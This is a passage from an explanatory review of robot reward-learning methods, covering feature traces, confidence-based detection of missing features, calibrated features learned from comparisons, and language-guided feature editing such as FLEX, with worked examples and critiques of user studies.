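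The method uses judgements such as which of two positions is closer to the laptop, which people would rarely get wrong. Bobu and colleagues reject the alternative of having the robot stop in many positions and ask for a number in each, perhaps 1 above the middle of the laptop, 0.4 near its edge and 0 well away from it. The robot would need a very large set of numbers to learn anything useful, and people are unreliable at giving precise ones.

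### One trace

The person takes hold of the arm, places the cup directly above the middle of the laptop, and moves it away until the distance feels comfortable. The robot records the states along the way. This recording is a *feature trace*, $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_n$, and the robot assumes that the feature never increases along it:

$$\phi(s_i)\ge\phi(s_j)\quad\text{whenever } i<j.$$

A small neural network learns $\phi$. Its input is the raw state, mainly the coordinates of the arm's joints and of the objects on the table, and its output is one feature value. For any two states, a *softmax* turns the network's values into a probability that $s$ ranks above $s'$:

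$$P(s\succ s')=\frac{e^{\phi(s)}}{e^{\phi(s)}+e^{\phi(s')}}.$$

If the network gives 0.9 to a state above the laptop and 0.2 to a state near the edge, the probability is about 0.67. The *ordering loss* covers every pair in which $s$ came before $s'$ on the same trace:

$$L_{\text{ord}}=-\sum\log P(s\succ s').$$

The pair above adds 0.40 to the loss, but would add 1.10 if its two values were swapped. Training adjusts the network to make the total loss small. If the person's hand briefly drifts back toward the laptop, some pairs will be in the wrong order, but the correct pairs should outnumber them.

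The ordering loss never compares states on different traces. The network could give one trace values from 1 down to 0.6 and another trace values from 0.4 down to 0, and both would be in perfect order. A further loss therefore ties starts to starts and ends to ends:

$$L_{\text{equiv}}=-\sum\bigl[\log P(s\succ s')+\log P(s'\succ s)\bigr].$$

This sum runs over all pairs of starts and all pairs of ends. The two probabilities in each term add up to 1, so the term is smallest when both are one half, that is, when the two states have the same value. Training minimizes $L_{\text{ord}}+\lambda L_{\text{equiv}}$, where $\lambda$ is the weight on the second loss.

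Neither loss specifies how quickly the feature should fall between the start and the end. The ordering loss spreads the values out along the trace, so the speed of the person's hand probably matters. If the robot records at a steady rate and the person moves slowly above the laptop and quickly beyond it, most of the recorded states will be above the laptop. The learned feature would then fall mostly in that region.

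By default, every trace starts at the feature's highest value and ends at its lowest. That doesn't suit every feature. Suppose the person wants the arm to avoid two vases and, to a lesser degree, the gap between them. A trace that starts in the gap should start below the maximum, so the person can give it a start value $v_0$ of, say, 80%. Before comparing this start with the others, the training procedure adds the missing 20% of the feature's range:

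$$\phi'(s_0)=\phi(s_0)+(1-v_0)(\phi_{\max}-\phi_{\min}).$$

The adjusted value has to match the starts of the other traces, so the state's unadjusted value ends up at about 80%. An optional end value $v_n$ works the same way at the bottom of the range, except that the procedure subtracts $v_n$ times the range.

A person who uses these optional values has to supply numbers, which the method was supposed to avoid, though at most two per trace. The features in the user study described below didn't need these values, so it is unclear how well novices would choose them.

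### 4,650 pairs from ten movements

The average trace in the 2022 article had 31 states. That makes $31\times30/2=465$ pairs in a known order, so ten such traces give 4,650 ordered pairs. They also give 45 pairs of starts and 45 pairs of ends, or 90 equivalence pairs. (The conference paper puts the average at 39 states, which would make 741 ordered pairs per trace.)

With so few equivalence pairs, training could produce a feature with quite different values at the starts of the traces. Bobu and colleagues therefore used each equivalence pair five times and set $\lambda$ to 10. This gives the 90 equivalence pairs the weight of 4,500, which nearly balances the two kinds of pairs.

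The 4,650 pairs come from far fewer human judgements. If state A ranks above B and B above C, then A ranks above C, so the order of the 30 neighbouring pairs in a trace settles the other 435. The person didn't judge those 30 pairs separately either, but chose a starting point, a route and a stopping point, and the robot divided the movement into states. Recording twice as often would produce 61 states and 1,830 pairs from the same movement.

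An ordering of 31 states can carry at most about 113 bits, whereas 465 independent yes-or-no answers could carry 465. The ordering reaches that maximum only if every order was equally likely beforehand. A smooth movement away from a laptop has one obvious order, so it must carry far less.

A single badly chosen starting point can also put many pairs in the wrong order. Suppose the person starts slightly to one side of the laptop's middle, crosses the middle at the sixth state, and carries on to the other side. All 15 pairs among the first six states are then in the wrong order. Someone who ranked 15 pairs separately would be very unlikely to get all of them wrong.

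Varied traces help the learner more than a larger number of pairs. Bobu and colleagues point out that ten copies of one trace would teach no more than a single copy. For the laptop, they recommend starting traces at several heights and moving away in different directions.

### Detecting that a feature is missing

Before the robot can ask for traces, it has to detect that it lacks a feature. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) showed how it could do this when somebody pushes its arm. The robot works out how the push changed its known features, then calculates the smallest push that would have changed them by the same amount. If the person pushed much harder than that, they were probably trying to change a feature the robot doesn't know.

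Take a simplified robot that knows only the height of the cup. A person who wants the cup away from the laptop pushes the arm with 4 units of force sideways and 3 units down. The total force is 5, but 3 units straight down would have lowered the cup just as much. The robot's confidence in its features is

$$\hat\beta\propto\frac{1}{\|a_H\|^2-\|a_H^*\|^2},$$

where $a_H$ is the actual push and $a_H^*$ is the smallest equivalent one. Here the denominator is $25-9=16$. Had the person pushed straight down, it would have been close to zero and the confidence very high.

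In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, the robot stops and asks for traces when its confidence falls below a threshold, which Bobu and colleagues set at 0.1 without extensive tuning. Under the confidence formula, a push twice as hard in the same direction leaves the robot with a quarter of the confidence, so it would ask people who push hard for traces more often than people who push gently.

In a test with 12 people, the 2020 study found that the robot's confidence was significantly higher when people corrected a feature it knew than when they corrected one it lacked. Another 12 people then corrected an arm while it was learning. When the relevant feature was missing, a robot that estimated its confidence ended up closer to the desired behaviour than one that fully trusted every push. When the feature was present, the two did about equally well. But when the robot that estimated its confidence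 couldn't explain a push, it could only disregard the push or stop, and had no way to learn what the person meant.

Detection fails when a known feature happens to explain the person's behaviour. In the 2020 study, people also demonstrated moving a cup while keeping it away from their own bodies, and the robot had no feature for distance from the person's body. From one starting position, some demonstrations also kept the cup away from a laptop. Given one of these, the robot inferred with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop, so it would have had no reason to ask for a new feature.

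The robot can also have low confidence in a feature it already has. When people were asked to keep the cup close to the table, most lowered it gradually. The best path under the robot's formula dropped to the table at once, so a single demonstration looked like a poor attempt. The robot identified the right feature when it used all 12 demonstrations. If it had acted on the first one alone, it might have asked for traces of a feature it already had.

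### From a feature to a penalty

A trace teaches the robot what "close to the laptop" means. It doesn't teach the robot whether being close is bad, let alone how bad. The robot therefore adds the new feature to its list with a weight of zero and goes back to the push it couldn't explain. It estimates the path the person wanted by bending its planned path in the direction of the push, and updates the weight:

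$$\theta'=\theta-\alpha\bigl(\Phi(\tau_H)-\Phi(\tau)\bigr).$$

$\Phi(\tau)$ is the feature's total along the planned path, $\Phi(\tau_H)$ is its total along the bent path, and $\alpha$ is a learning rate set by the designer. The weight acts as a cost here, so a push that lowers the feature's total raises the weight. In the terms used for side effects, the robot has learned the penalty function

$$R_N(s)=\theta\,\phi(s).$$

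In an invented example, the planned path has a laptop total of 12, the push reduces it to 4, and $\alpha$ is 0.1. The weight rises from 0 to 0.8, so the original path now has a penalty of 9.6. If a detour takes four extra steps with a penalty of 1 each, the robot takes the detour.

Suppose the same person pushes more timidly and the total falls only to 10. The weight becomes 0.2 and the penalty 2.4, so the robot keeps carrying coffee over the laptop until somebody pushes it again. The robot treats the size of the push as a measure of how much the person cares. Asking the person directly about severity might well be more reliable, and the robot could now use the answer.

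The planner that puts the task first and reduces side effects within a slack could use the new feature without a weight if this is the only side effect, because multiplying the feature by 0.2 or 0.8 doesn't change which path has the lowest total. With two taught features, such as distance to a laptop and distance to a vase, the weights can change which path the planner chooses. Training scales each feature to a similar range, so the traces don't show that a wet laptop is worse than a broken vase.

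### Six features on a robot arm

Bobu and colleagues tested six features on a JACO robot arm, which has seven joints. Someone who knew how the method worked provided the traces.

| Feature | What raises it | How the expert taught it |
|---|---|---|
| Table | Height above the table | Moved down to the table from various heights |
| Coffee | Tilting the cup | Started with the cup upside down and turned it upright |
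| Laptop | Being within 30 cm of the laptop, measured horizontally | Moved outwards from the middle of the laptop |
| Test laptop location | The same, with the laptop somewhere new | Did the same with the laptop in several places |
| Proxemics | Being near the person, especially in front of them | Moved away from the person, going further in front than to the sides |
| Between objects | Being near either of two objects or, less strongly, between them | Combined several kinds of trace, some with start or end values |

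The expert gave 20 traces for each feature, or 40 for "test laptop location" and "between objects". The researchers trained networks on random selections of these traces and compared the learned feature values with the true ones in 10,000 states across the arm's reach. Many of these states were far from any trace.

Four traces were enough to learn the table and laptop features well. With ten, the learned values closely resembled the true ones for most of the six features. The exception was the between-objects feature, where the network learned the general shape but missed the finer structure. More traces generally reduced the error, and also made the result depend less on which traces the robot got.

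These are good results for so little teaching, but the researchers helped by giving each network only positions or only orientations, because training on both at once was surprisingly difficult. A household robot would have no basis for choosing between them when its owner starts teaching it.

### Traces compared with demonstrations

The main baseline was deep *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward from demonstrations of the task. In the deep version, a neural network computes the reward from the raw state, so it has to learn the relevant features and their importance at the same time.

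In each of three tests, the true reward depended on one feature the robot already had and one it lacked. The comparison network was also given the features the robot already had. It received more data as well, with ten demonstrations averaging 61 states (about 610 in total), compared with ten traces averaging 31 states (about 310).

The reward learned through traces was closer to the true one at every amount of data. It improved with more traces, while the competing method did not improve steadily with more demonstrations. The researchers also planned paths between 100 random pairs of start and goal positions, and the paths based on traces scored significantly better.

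Bobu and colleagues suggest several reasons for this. Traces let a person teach what matters separately from how much it matters. They also take the robot into bad states, such as directly above the laptop, which a good demonstration avoids. And a trace gives information about the order of its states, whereas a demonstration only indicates that the whole path is good.

Another likely reason is that the tests suited the method. The true reward was always a weighted sum of features, which is the form the method assumes, while the rival network had to learn that form from ten or fewer demonstrations. A preference that doesn't fit a weighted sum, such as avoiding the laptop only when the cup is full, would be a harder test.

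The researchers also taught rewards with no features known at the start. With one, two or three features to learn, the new method used up to 10 traces and one demonstration per feature, while the rival method used up to 10 demonstrations per feature. The rival eventually matched the new method when the table feature was the only one to learn, but it did worse with two or three features.

However, the difference in the quality of the planned paths across all three tasks was not significant. It became significant only after the researchers left out the one-feature task. They had expected that task to be easy for the rival, but they excluded it after seeing the first result, which somewhat weakens the second.

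These comparisons all count data in states, traces or demonstrations. Neither paper reports how long a person takes to give a trace or a demonstration. A trace is probably quicker because it covers only the part of the arm's movement that matters for one feature, but a person who teaches three features has to give three sets of traces.

### Twelve people with a mouse

Bobu and colleagues had planned to let novices teach the real arm. Because of the pandemic, 12 people instead taught a simulated arm by dragging it across a screen with a mouse. All of them had a technical background, and 11 were men.

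The participants watched an instructional video, read a manual and practised for about ten minutes. For practice, they gave ten traces for distance from a person and saw what the robot had learned. They then taught the table, laptop and proxemics features with ten traces each, so every participant gave at least 40 traces.

The novices' features had far smaller errors than untrained networks ($p<0.0001$). They did not differ significantly from features taught by experts in the same simulator ($p=0.096$). With only 12 participants, that doesn't show that novices teach as well as experts, and Bobu and colleagues, who expected some loss of quality, don't claim that it does.

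Participants generally found it easy to think of traces and understood how the traces affected the feature. The evidence that teaching took little time or effort was weaker. Some complained about the mouse, and one thought moving the arm by hand would have been much easier. On a flat screen, it is hard to judge how far a gripper is from a laptop.

Participants who taught all three features better than average were more confident that the robot had learned correctly, even before they saw the result. A robot might therefore learn something useful by asking people whether they think the lesson went well.

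Next, the researchers used the novices' features to learn rewards. When the robot lacked only one feature, combining the novices' version of it with an expert's corrections led to a more accurate reward than the rival method, which had expert demonstrations from the real arm.

The advantage over the rival was no longer significant when the robot learned every feature from the novices, even though an expert gave the demonstrations that combined the features. Each taught feature had errors, so the reward contained no accurate feature. Bobu and colleagues caution against making too much of this result, because only the rival had data from the real arm. Their caution is reasonable, but they have not shown that novices would do better with a real arm.

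The robot also has no way to reject a badly taught feature. Bobu and colleagues suggest two fixes for future work. The robot could check whether its confidence in the original push has risen, or it could show the person what it has learned and let them decide whether to keep it.

### Knowing what to teach

The researchers told participants which features to teach and showed them pictures of the correct values. Nobody would do that at home. Bobu and colleagues argue that a person who has just pushed the arm should know what they were trying to correct, which seems fair for a laptop but less convincing for something like comfort. A person might push the arm because its movements feel unpleasant, and not know where to start a trace of "unpleasant". *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* doesn't test whether people can teach a feature they had to identify themselves.

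However, the person can teach the robot about spills before an accident happens. They only have to foresee that coffee above a laptop is a bad idea, and the demonstration can use an empty cup held above the laptop.

When an effect is dangerous to approach, the person can use a virtual robot. *Extended Reality System for Robotic Learning from Human Demonstration* (Ngui, McBeth and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which people guide a virtual arm, and reports results comparable to those from a physical arm.

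### Features without a downhill path

Some features are difficult to teach with a movement. To teach a robot to slow down near objects, a person would have to vary the arm's speed as well as its position, and Bobu and colleagues expect this to make informative traces harder to give. They also think features with sudden jumps would be cumbersome to teach.

The rug from the box-pushing example has such a jump. Every part of the rug is equally bad to push the box over, and the bare floor is harmless, so the correct feature is 1 on the rug and 0 on the floor. A trace from the middle of the rug to the floor satisfies the assumption that the feature never increases, because the assumption allows neighbouring states to have equal values.

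The ordering loss penalizes ties, though. Two states with the same value add 0.69 to the loss, and the network can reduce that by giving the earlier state a higher value. Training will therefore tend to teach the network that the middle of the rug is worse than its edge. The robot might then treat a shortcut across a corner as nearly harmless, even though it would dirty the rug just as badly as crossing the middle. Recording only the start and end of each trace would avoid this problem, but each trace would then provide one ordered pair instead of 465.

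A person could describe the missing feature instead of demonstrating it through movement. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), a language model turns spoken-style corrections into features.

### Correlated and missing inputs

Even a perfect trace may fit several features. Moving the cup away from the laptop also changes the arm's joint angles and the cup's distance from everything else on the table. The network can use any of these to order the states correctly, and ten traces provide little evidence about which one the person meant.

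The researchers ran into this problem as soon as they gave the network more inputs. A full description of the arm and objects takes 97 numbers, many of them redundant, and networks trained on all of them often learned the wrong pattern. Cutting the description to 36 numbers helped, but the networks still learned the proxemics and test laptop location features less well. An automatic procedure for choosing between positions and orientations was right about 85% of the time, and the learned feature was worse when it chose wrongly.

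In October 2026, another group, Ngui, McBeth and Amato, tested the method in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*. They placed a cup next to the laptop and wanted the arm to avoid only the laptop. The original method had learned to avoid a laptop standing alone. With the cup beside it, both the original method and the group's own models learned high values around both objects' original positions. While the objects stay in place, moving the arm away from one also moves it away from the other.

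Ngui and colleagues instead had the person move the laptop out of the robot's way while the robot repeated the same motion, so the arm's movement could no longer explain the change. One of their models, which describes the scene by each object's type, properties and position relative to the gripper, learned roughly the right feature from these edits. The original method still failed to link the feature to the laptop.

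No number of traces can teach a feature that depends on information missing from the raw state. In another test, the arm had to avoid the laptop only when carrying an open cup. Ngui and colleagues gave traces with an open cup and an equal number of "no preference" traces with a closed one. The original method's input had no entry for whether the cup was open, so the method learned the same feature for both. Two models whose input included this property had almost no error with the closed cup.

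Ngui and colleagues entered the objects' types and properties by hand, so their models still depend on a designer thinking to record whether a cup is open. They also made all the traces themselves. They plan to study when people would naturally correct the robot and when they would rather move the laptop.

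## Refining features with comparisons and with language

In the novice study, people gave ten traces for each feature, and those traces did not include context. An owner may want the arm well away from a hot stove and not care where it goes when the stove is off. To teach this with traces, the owner would have to repeat the movement at several temperatures. Some newer methods instead have people answer questions about a feature or describe it in words.

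### Saying which features mattered

A person's choice between two options doesn't show why they made it. In *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) asked for the reason as well. Their participants chose between two mushrooms, each with six features, such as colour, weight and smell. Some also compared the mushrooms feature by feature, and some described which features had mattered.

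The learner treats every feature the person doesn't mention as irrelevant to that choice, and makes extra training data by swapping the values of those features between the two options. Suppose route A crosses bare floor and uses the left door, while route B crosses the rug and uses the right door. If the person picks A "because of the rug", the learner can add a comparison in which the bare-floor route uses the right door and still wins. If only one of six features matters, the learner can swap or keep each of the other five, so one answer can yield up to $2^5=32$ comparisons, including the original.

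In simulation, this helped most when only one feature affected the reward. But people don't mention everything they care about. If route A was also quieter, and the person disliked noise but mentioned only the rug, the swapped comparisons would teach the robot that noise doesn't matter.

The researchers measured effort in a study of 36 people, with 12 answering each type of question. Those who compared every feature found it harder to describe their preferences than those who only picked a mushroom ($p=0.02$). They also took longer and were more frustrated. Those who described the important features did not differ significantly from the mushroom-only group on any of these measures.

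This result is encouraging but strange, because the descriptive questions, as the paper describes them, also include the feature-by-feature comparisons. Participants who did more work apparently found it less demanding. With 12 different people in each group, chance could explain much of the result. The participants also worked from scoring rules that the researchers gave them, so they always knew which features mattered.

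### Calibrated features

The next step was to use comparisons to change a feature the robot already has. In *Context Matters*, Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025) observe that a stove being hot changes how much the distance to it matters for safety, but not how much a person values safety. They call a feature that accounts for this a *calibrated feature*.

To teach a feature, a person compares two states of the robot and picks the one that better respects that feature given the context, or says that they are equal. For distance to a laptop, holding an empty mug near the laptop is better than holding a full one there. For distance to the stove, any two states with the stove off are equal. The person ignores everything else in the scene, whereas an ordinary comparison or a severity label depends on all of the scene's good and bad points together.

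A small neural network then rescales the feature. Its inputs are the base feature $\phi(s)$ and the whole state $s$, and its output is a new value $\phi'(s)$ between 0 and 1. Nobody has to specify that heat is the relevant part of the state, because the network can learn this from the answers. The probability that one state beats another comes from the same softmax formula as for traces, and each answer adds

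$$-\,y\log P(s_1\succ s_2)-(1-y)\log P(s_2\succ s_1)$$

to the loss. Here $y$ is 1 if the person chose the first state, 0 if they chose the second and ½ if they called the states equal. An "equal" answer pulls the two values together. Training gives these answers ten times the weight of the others, since they show where the feature should stop mattering.

The robot's reward is a weighted sum of calibrated features, with weights learned from ordinary comparisons. In an invented example, the weight on stove distance is 5 and each step lowers the reward by 1. At 20 cm from the stove, the calibrated feature is 1 when the stove is off and 0.2 when it is hot. Passing the hot stove lowers the reward by $5\times(1-0.2)=4$, so the robot takes a three-step detour, which lowers it by only 3. When the stove is cold, the weight is still 5 but passing it loses nothing, so the robot goes straight.

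### Simulated answers and twelve people

Forsey-Smerek and colleagues first tested the method with simulated people and a simulated arm that carried a block, a cup or a utensil. The state had 23 numbers, including the stove's heat and, depending on the object, the block's weight, the cup's fullness or the utensil's sharpness. They compared the method with one that trained a single network on several rewards at once, in the hope that the network would learn the effects of context.

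Both methods received 100 answers in advance when context affected one feature, and 300 when it affected three. They then learned new rewards from a few more comparisons. The table shows how often the resulting rewards picked the better of two states after five comparisons:

| Features that depend on context | Calibrated features | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| One (nine tests) | 75–86% | 65–74% |
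| All three (three tests) | 79–81% | 71–75% |

The tests with one context-dependent feature favoured calibrated features, because the researchers specified which feature it was and used all 100 answers on it. The competing method had to infer this. In the fairer tests, with three such features, the lead shrank to between 4 and 9 percentage points.

The paper also reports that the method needs a tenth as many preference queries as rival methods for the same accuracy. This count leaves out the answers given in advance. If two robots each start with 100 answers, and one then needs 10 more comparisons while the other needs 100, the totals are 110 and 200, so the first robot needs 55% as many answers as the second. The saving grows if the owner teaches many tasks with the same features.

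The learned features often failed to show that distance stops mattering when the stove is off or the cup is empty. The researchers attribute this to random sampling. Their simulated user treated the stove as irrelevant only when its heat was exactly zero, and a heat drawn at random between 0 and 1 is almost never exactly zero. The robot therefore had practically no chance to ask about a stove that was off.

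This didn't happen in the study with real people, which used a few fixed levels of heat and sharpness. Twelve participants taught a robot how stove heat should affect its distance from the stove, and how a utensil's sharpness should affect its distance from a person. They answered 100 questions about each. The researchers trained one model on the first 25 answers, one on the first 50 and one on all 100. The participants then rated how well each of these models and the original feature matched their preferences, without knowing which was which.

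| Answers used | Mean rating (4 to 28) | Mean rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (original feature) | 12.3 | 3.3 |
| 25 | 19.4 | 2.9 |
| 50 | 22.3 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 22.7 | 1.8 |

Every calibrated model had significantly higher ratings than the original feature, and 50 answers were significantly better than 25. Going from 50 to 100 answers made no significant difference, and for stove distance the ratings were identical.

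According to the instructions, 100 questions would take participants 8 to 10 minutes, or 5 to 6 seconds each. At that rate, fifty answers per feature would take about five minutes, which seems bearable for a feature the robot can reuse. However, the participants judged coloured maps of feature values. They never saw a robot act on what they had taught it, and they did not try another way of teaching.

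Their preferences varied. For utensils, six of the 12 participants wanted roughly the same thing, and the other six described five variations. One participant wanted the hand to stay further from a hotter stove, except when it held a spatula. If a manufacturer shipped a robot with the common preference installed, about half of these people would want to correct something.

### Correcting the features in words

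Before answering the questions, the participants wrote their preference in a sentence or two. One wrote, "The hotter the stove is the further away the hand should be." A robot that could turn this sentence into a feature would have needed to ask far fewer questions.

Language models make this possible because they can write the code that computes a feature. In *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) gave a language model a person's demonstration and the path the robot would have taken, and asked which feature explained the difference. When the feature was distance to a laptop and the laptop moved, the robot's path under their method, ALGAE, scored 0.93 on a scale from the worst path (0) to the best (1). The path scored 0.61 when a language model wrote the whole reward without this comparison. For distance to a person, both methods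 scored 0.53.

ALGAE can only add features. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* presents a later method called FLEX, which can also broaden and remove them. The person watches the robot's current path and types a correction, such as "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" A language model, GPT-4o in the experiments, then makes up to three kinds of edit:

1. *Add.* The model checks whether the existing features cover the correction. If they don't, it names a new one, such as distance to the laptop, and writes a short program to compute it.
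2. *Generalize.* It states the purpose behind the correction and broadens features to match, for example from laptops to all electronic devices.
3. *Mask.* It goes through the features one at a time and removes any that the task doesn't need.

Masking comes last so that the model judges each feature in its final form. The robot then estimates the weights $\theta$ from demonstrations, on the assumption that people are more likely to demonstrate paths with higher rewards:

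$$P(\tau\mid\theta)\propto e^{\theta^{\mathsf T}\Phi(\tau)},$$

where $\Phi(\tau)$ lists the feature totals along path $\tau$. It plans a new path, and the person can correct it again.

The sentence therefore determines which features are on the list, while their weights come from the demonstrations. FLEX does not use anything a sentence conveys about importance. If the owner asks the robot to stay *even further* from the laptop, the request has no direct effect on the weight. Nor does the robot use the two severity labels a person gives by saying that a wet laptop would be a disaster and a wet napkin a nuisance.

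### Results with FLEX

The first tests used small grids in which a robot had to avoid, for instance, a stove and a kettle but could ignore a fridge. Seven scenarios required different combinations of edits. One rival started with a long list of features and only removed some. Another asked the language model for a complete new list in one go. The scores use the same 0-to-1 scale:

| Method | Add only | Generalize only | Mask only | All three |
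|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLEX | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| ALGAE | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| Long list, then mask | 0.95 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| New list in one go | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.78 |

Asking for everything at once did worst on the simplest job, adding one feature, so splitting the request into steps was worth the trouble.

In a longer test, a simulated arm carried coffee through five scenes and kept its features from one scene to the next. The user first mistakenly asked the arm to go near a bowl, and FLEX added a bowl feature. This did no harm until the bowl appeared beside the laptop and the arm carried the coffee towards them. The user then told the arm to ignore the bowl, and FLEX removed the feature.

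Next, a phone lay beside the laptop. The robot kept clear of both, although it had no feature for phones, and the user was satisfied. The missing feature became apparent only when somebody took the laptop away and the robot carried coffee over the phone. A person who judges the features by watching the robot can miss a fault like this as long as the objects stay in the same place. Merker and colleagues have the robot name a feature that the person neglected while teaching it.

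Twelve people, five of them new to robots, typed corrections for a simulated arm. Each person made five corrections with FLEX, five with ALGAE and five with the masking method. They rated FLEX significantly higher than both other methods for understanding what they wanted, and significantly higher than ALGAE for task performance and for leaving other behaviour alone. Ratings for ease of use did not differ significantly.

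As in the mushroom study, the researchers chose the preferences. They also showed participants the ideal path next to the robot's path, which made it much easier to see what was wrong. They later tested the participants' sentences together with experts' demonstrations on a real arm. The study therefore shows that people can put a visible difference into words, but not that one person can provide both the sentences and the demonstrations.

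### Vague wording and wrong features

The researchers also ran each kind of edit 105 times on its own. Adding went wrong in 8.6% of trials, generalizing in 5.7% and masking in 3.8%. If these errors were independent, about one correction in six would involve at least one wrong edit. The grid scores are much better than that rate suggests. Perhaps many errors are harmless, since learning from the demonstrations can give a needless feature a weight near zero, though it can't give any weight to a feature that the language model has removed.

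Some of these errors may come from ambiguous instructions rather than from the language model. The paper's appendix uses the sentence "Don't burn yourself on the stove" throughout. In three scenarios the robot starts with the same two features, distance to the goal and to the fridge, but the correct edits differ. In the first, the robot should add the stove, broaden it to all heat sources and keep the fridge. In the second, it should add the stove and drop the fridge. In the third, it should add the stove, broaden it to all heat sources and drop the fridge. The rooms may have contained different objects, but the sentence alone doesn't show whether the speaker is also worried about other heat sources, such as a kettle.

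*GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026), the source of FLEX's generalizing step, gives a similar example. Someone who packs a paintbrush may be packing art supplies, including modelling clay, or only painting supplies. FLEX relies on the language model's common sense to choose, and acknowledges that this fails for personal or unusual preferences. The participant who made an exception for spatulas would probably have had to state it explicitly.

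Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, tested how well a language model could use vague instructions to identify which of a robot's inputs mattered. When the instructions named no object, as in "Stay away", only 53% of the inputs it marked were relevant, compared with 79% for clear instructions. They then had a language model guess the missing words by comparing the person's demonstration with the shortest path. It guessed correctly 76% of the time, and with its guesses added to the instructions, 71% of the marked inputs were relevant.

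How the robot uses the language model's guesses also matters, because some are wrong. When Hwang and colleagues deleted every input the language model had marked irrelevant, the robot learned poorly, because some of those inputs were needed. It learned better when training only discouraged the reward from depending on them, so the reward could still use an input if the demonstrations showed it was needed. FLEX deletes masked features, so a wrongly deleted feature stays missing until a later correction restores it.

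### Traces, comparisons and sentences side by side

| | Trace | Comparison on one feature | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the person must know | Where the feature is strongest and how to move away from there | Which of two visible states respects it better | What the robot did wrong, and a word for it |
| What one answer provides | An order for about 30 states | One of three answers, at most 1.6 bits | The name of a feature |
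| Measured effort | No times reported | 5 to 6 seconds expected | No times reported |
| Typical error | The network learns something that changes along with the feature | The questions miss an important context | The words fit several features |

The FLEX sessions lasted an hour and included 15 corrections, a ten-minute tutorial and questionnaires. A correction therefore took at most a little over three minutes on average, including the time to watch the robot. That is much longer than a comparison takes, but one sentence may replace dozens of comparisons.

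The language model and its instructions supply much of the information that makes a sentence seem the most informative kind of human input. Someone who asks the robot to avoid the laptop hasn't specified a distance. The sample program in FLEX's instructions to the language model has a margin of 0.4, presumably metres, and a feature that copies it will ignore the laptop beyond that margin, whatever distance the owner had in mind. A person giving a trace shows the distance by stopping where they feel comfortable, and comparisons let them show how it should change as the cup fills up.

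It would make sense to describe a feature in a sentence and then refine it with one of the other methods. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues suggest this for future work, with a language model writing the base features and something like traces supplying dense data within one important context. The weight would still have to come from somewhere else, as it does with traces.

### Features absent from the inputs

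Neither traces nor comparisons can teach a feature that depends on information missing from the robot's state. In *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, Katz, Maleki and colleagues asked 15 drivers 100 questions each about which of two simulated drives they preferred. A network trained on the answers learned one extra feature per driver, which improved predictions of later choices by 2% to 21% for 14 of the 15 drivers.

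The network's inputs included the distance to the other car but not whether that car was ahead or behind, so one driver's feature had the same value in both cases. After the researchers added that information as an input, the feature showed that this driver preferred to be in front, a preference the driver had been expressing all along.

FLEX can add a feature that is missing from the robot's list, but the programs it writes can use only the positions and properties in a description of the scene. It could generalize from laptops to phones because the description already listed both as "electronic". If the description doesn't include whether a cup is full, FLEX can't write a feature that applies only when the cup is full.

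Language can do more when the robot has a camera. *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback* (Santos, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot whose map recorded only the shapes of obstacles, so an expensive rug looked like open floor. A person could tell the robot not to drive over the rug. An image model then found the rug in the camera picture, and the robot marked that part of the map as forbidden. This is the only method here that lets a person add something absent from the robot's planning map. The camera must be able to see it, however, so the method would not help with the heat of a stove that looks the same hot or cold.

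Vague wording causes errors here too. When the researchers asked the robot to avoid a "floormat and weights", it marked off 0.83 times the correct area, which left at least a sixth of the real area unprotected. When they called the same place an "exercise station", it marked off four times the correct area, including most of the room. The method also doesn't distinguish degrees of harm, so if the rug covered the whole hallway, the robot would have no permitted route and no way to choose the least damaging route.

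## Telling people which feature their teaching neglected

A robot can have every feature it needs and still learn to carry coffee too close to a laptop. The person teaching it may care about four things: keeping the cup upright, keeping it low over the table, and staying away from both the laptop and other people. Watching all four while guiding a robot arm by hand is hard, so the person may do three well but pass the laptop at a different distance every time.

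Merker and colleagues developed a method in which the robot works out which feature the demonstrations neglected, names it, and asks for a few more demonstrations.

### Neglect or indifference

Like FLEX, the method assumes that people are more likely to demonstrate paths with higher rewards. It adds a number $\beta_i$ for how carefully the person attended to feature $i$:

$$P(\tau\mid\theta,\beta)\propto\exp\Bigl(\sum_i\beta_i\,\theta_i\,\phi_i(\tau)\Bigr).$$

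As before, $\theta_i$ is the feature's weight and $\phi_i(\tau)$ is its total along path $\tau$. In the formula, $\beta_i$ and $\theta_i$ appear only as a product. $\beta_i$ is zero if the person forgot about the laptop, and $\theta_i$ is zero if they don't mind coffee above a laptop. Either way, the laptop drops out of the formula and the demonstrations look the same. A standard learner assumes the person took equal care with every feature, so it infers that they don't mind.

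More demonstrations of the same kind wouldn't settle the matter. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved more generally that any behaviour is compatible with any preferences, given a suitable account of how the person turns preferences into actions. They also showed that the simplest account isn't reliably the right one. A learner therefore has to assume something about the person. Merker and colleagues' robot tries to make its assumption true by asking the person to attend to the laptop.

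### A test based on variation

People who attend to a feature tend to keep it about the same from one demonstration to the next. This idea is established in robot learning. For example, *Learning Task Priorities from Demonstrations* (2017) used low variability to work out which of a robot's tasks had priority. Merker and colleagues treat high variability as a reason to ask a question.

In an invented example, a person gives a robot five demonstrations. The cup's distance from the laptop is 10, 40, 20, 50 and 30 cm, a variance of 250. Its height above the table is 9, 11, 10, 12 and 8 cm, a variance of 2.5. The variances aren't directly comparable, because the arm may have much more room to move sideways than up and down. The robot therefore compares each one with the variances produced by simulated teachers who attended to that feature and by others who ignored it.

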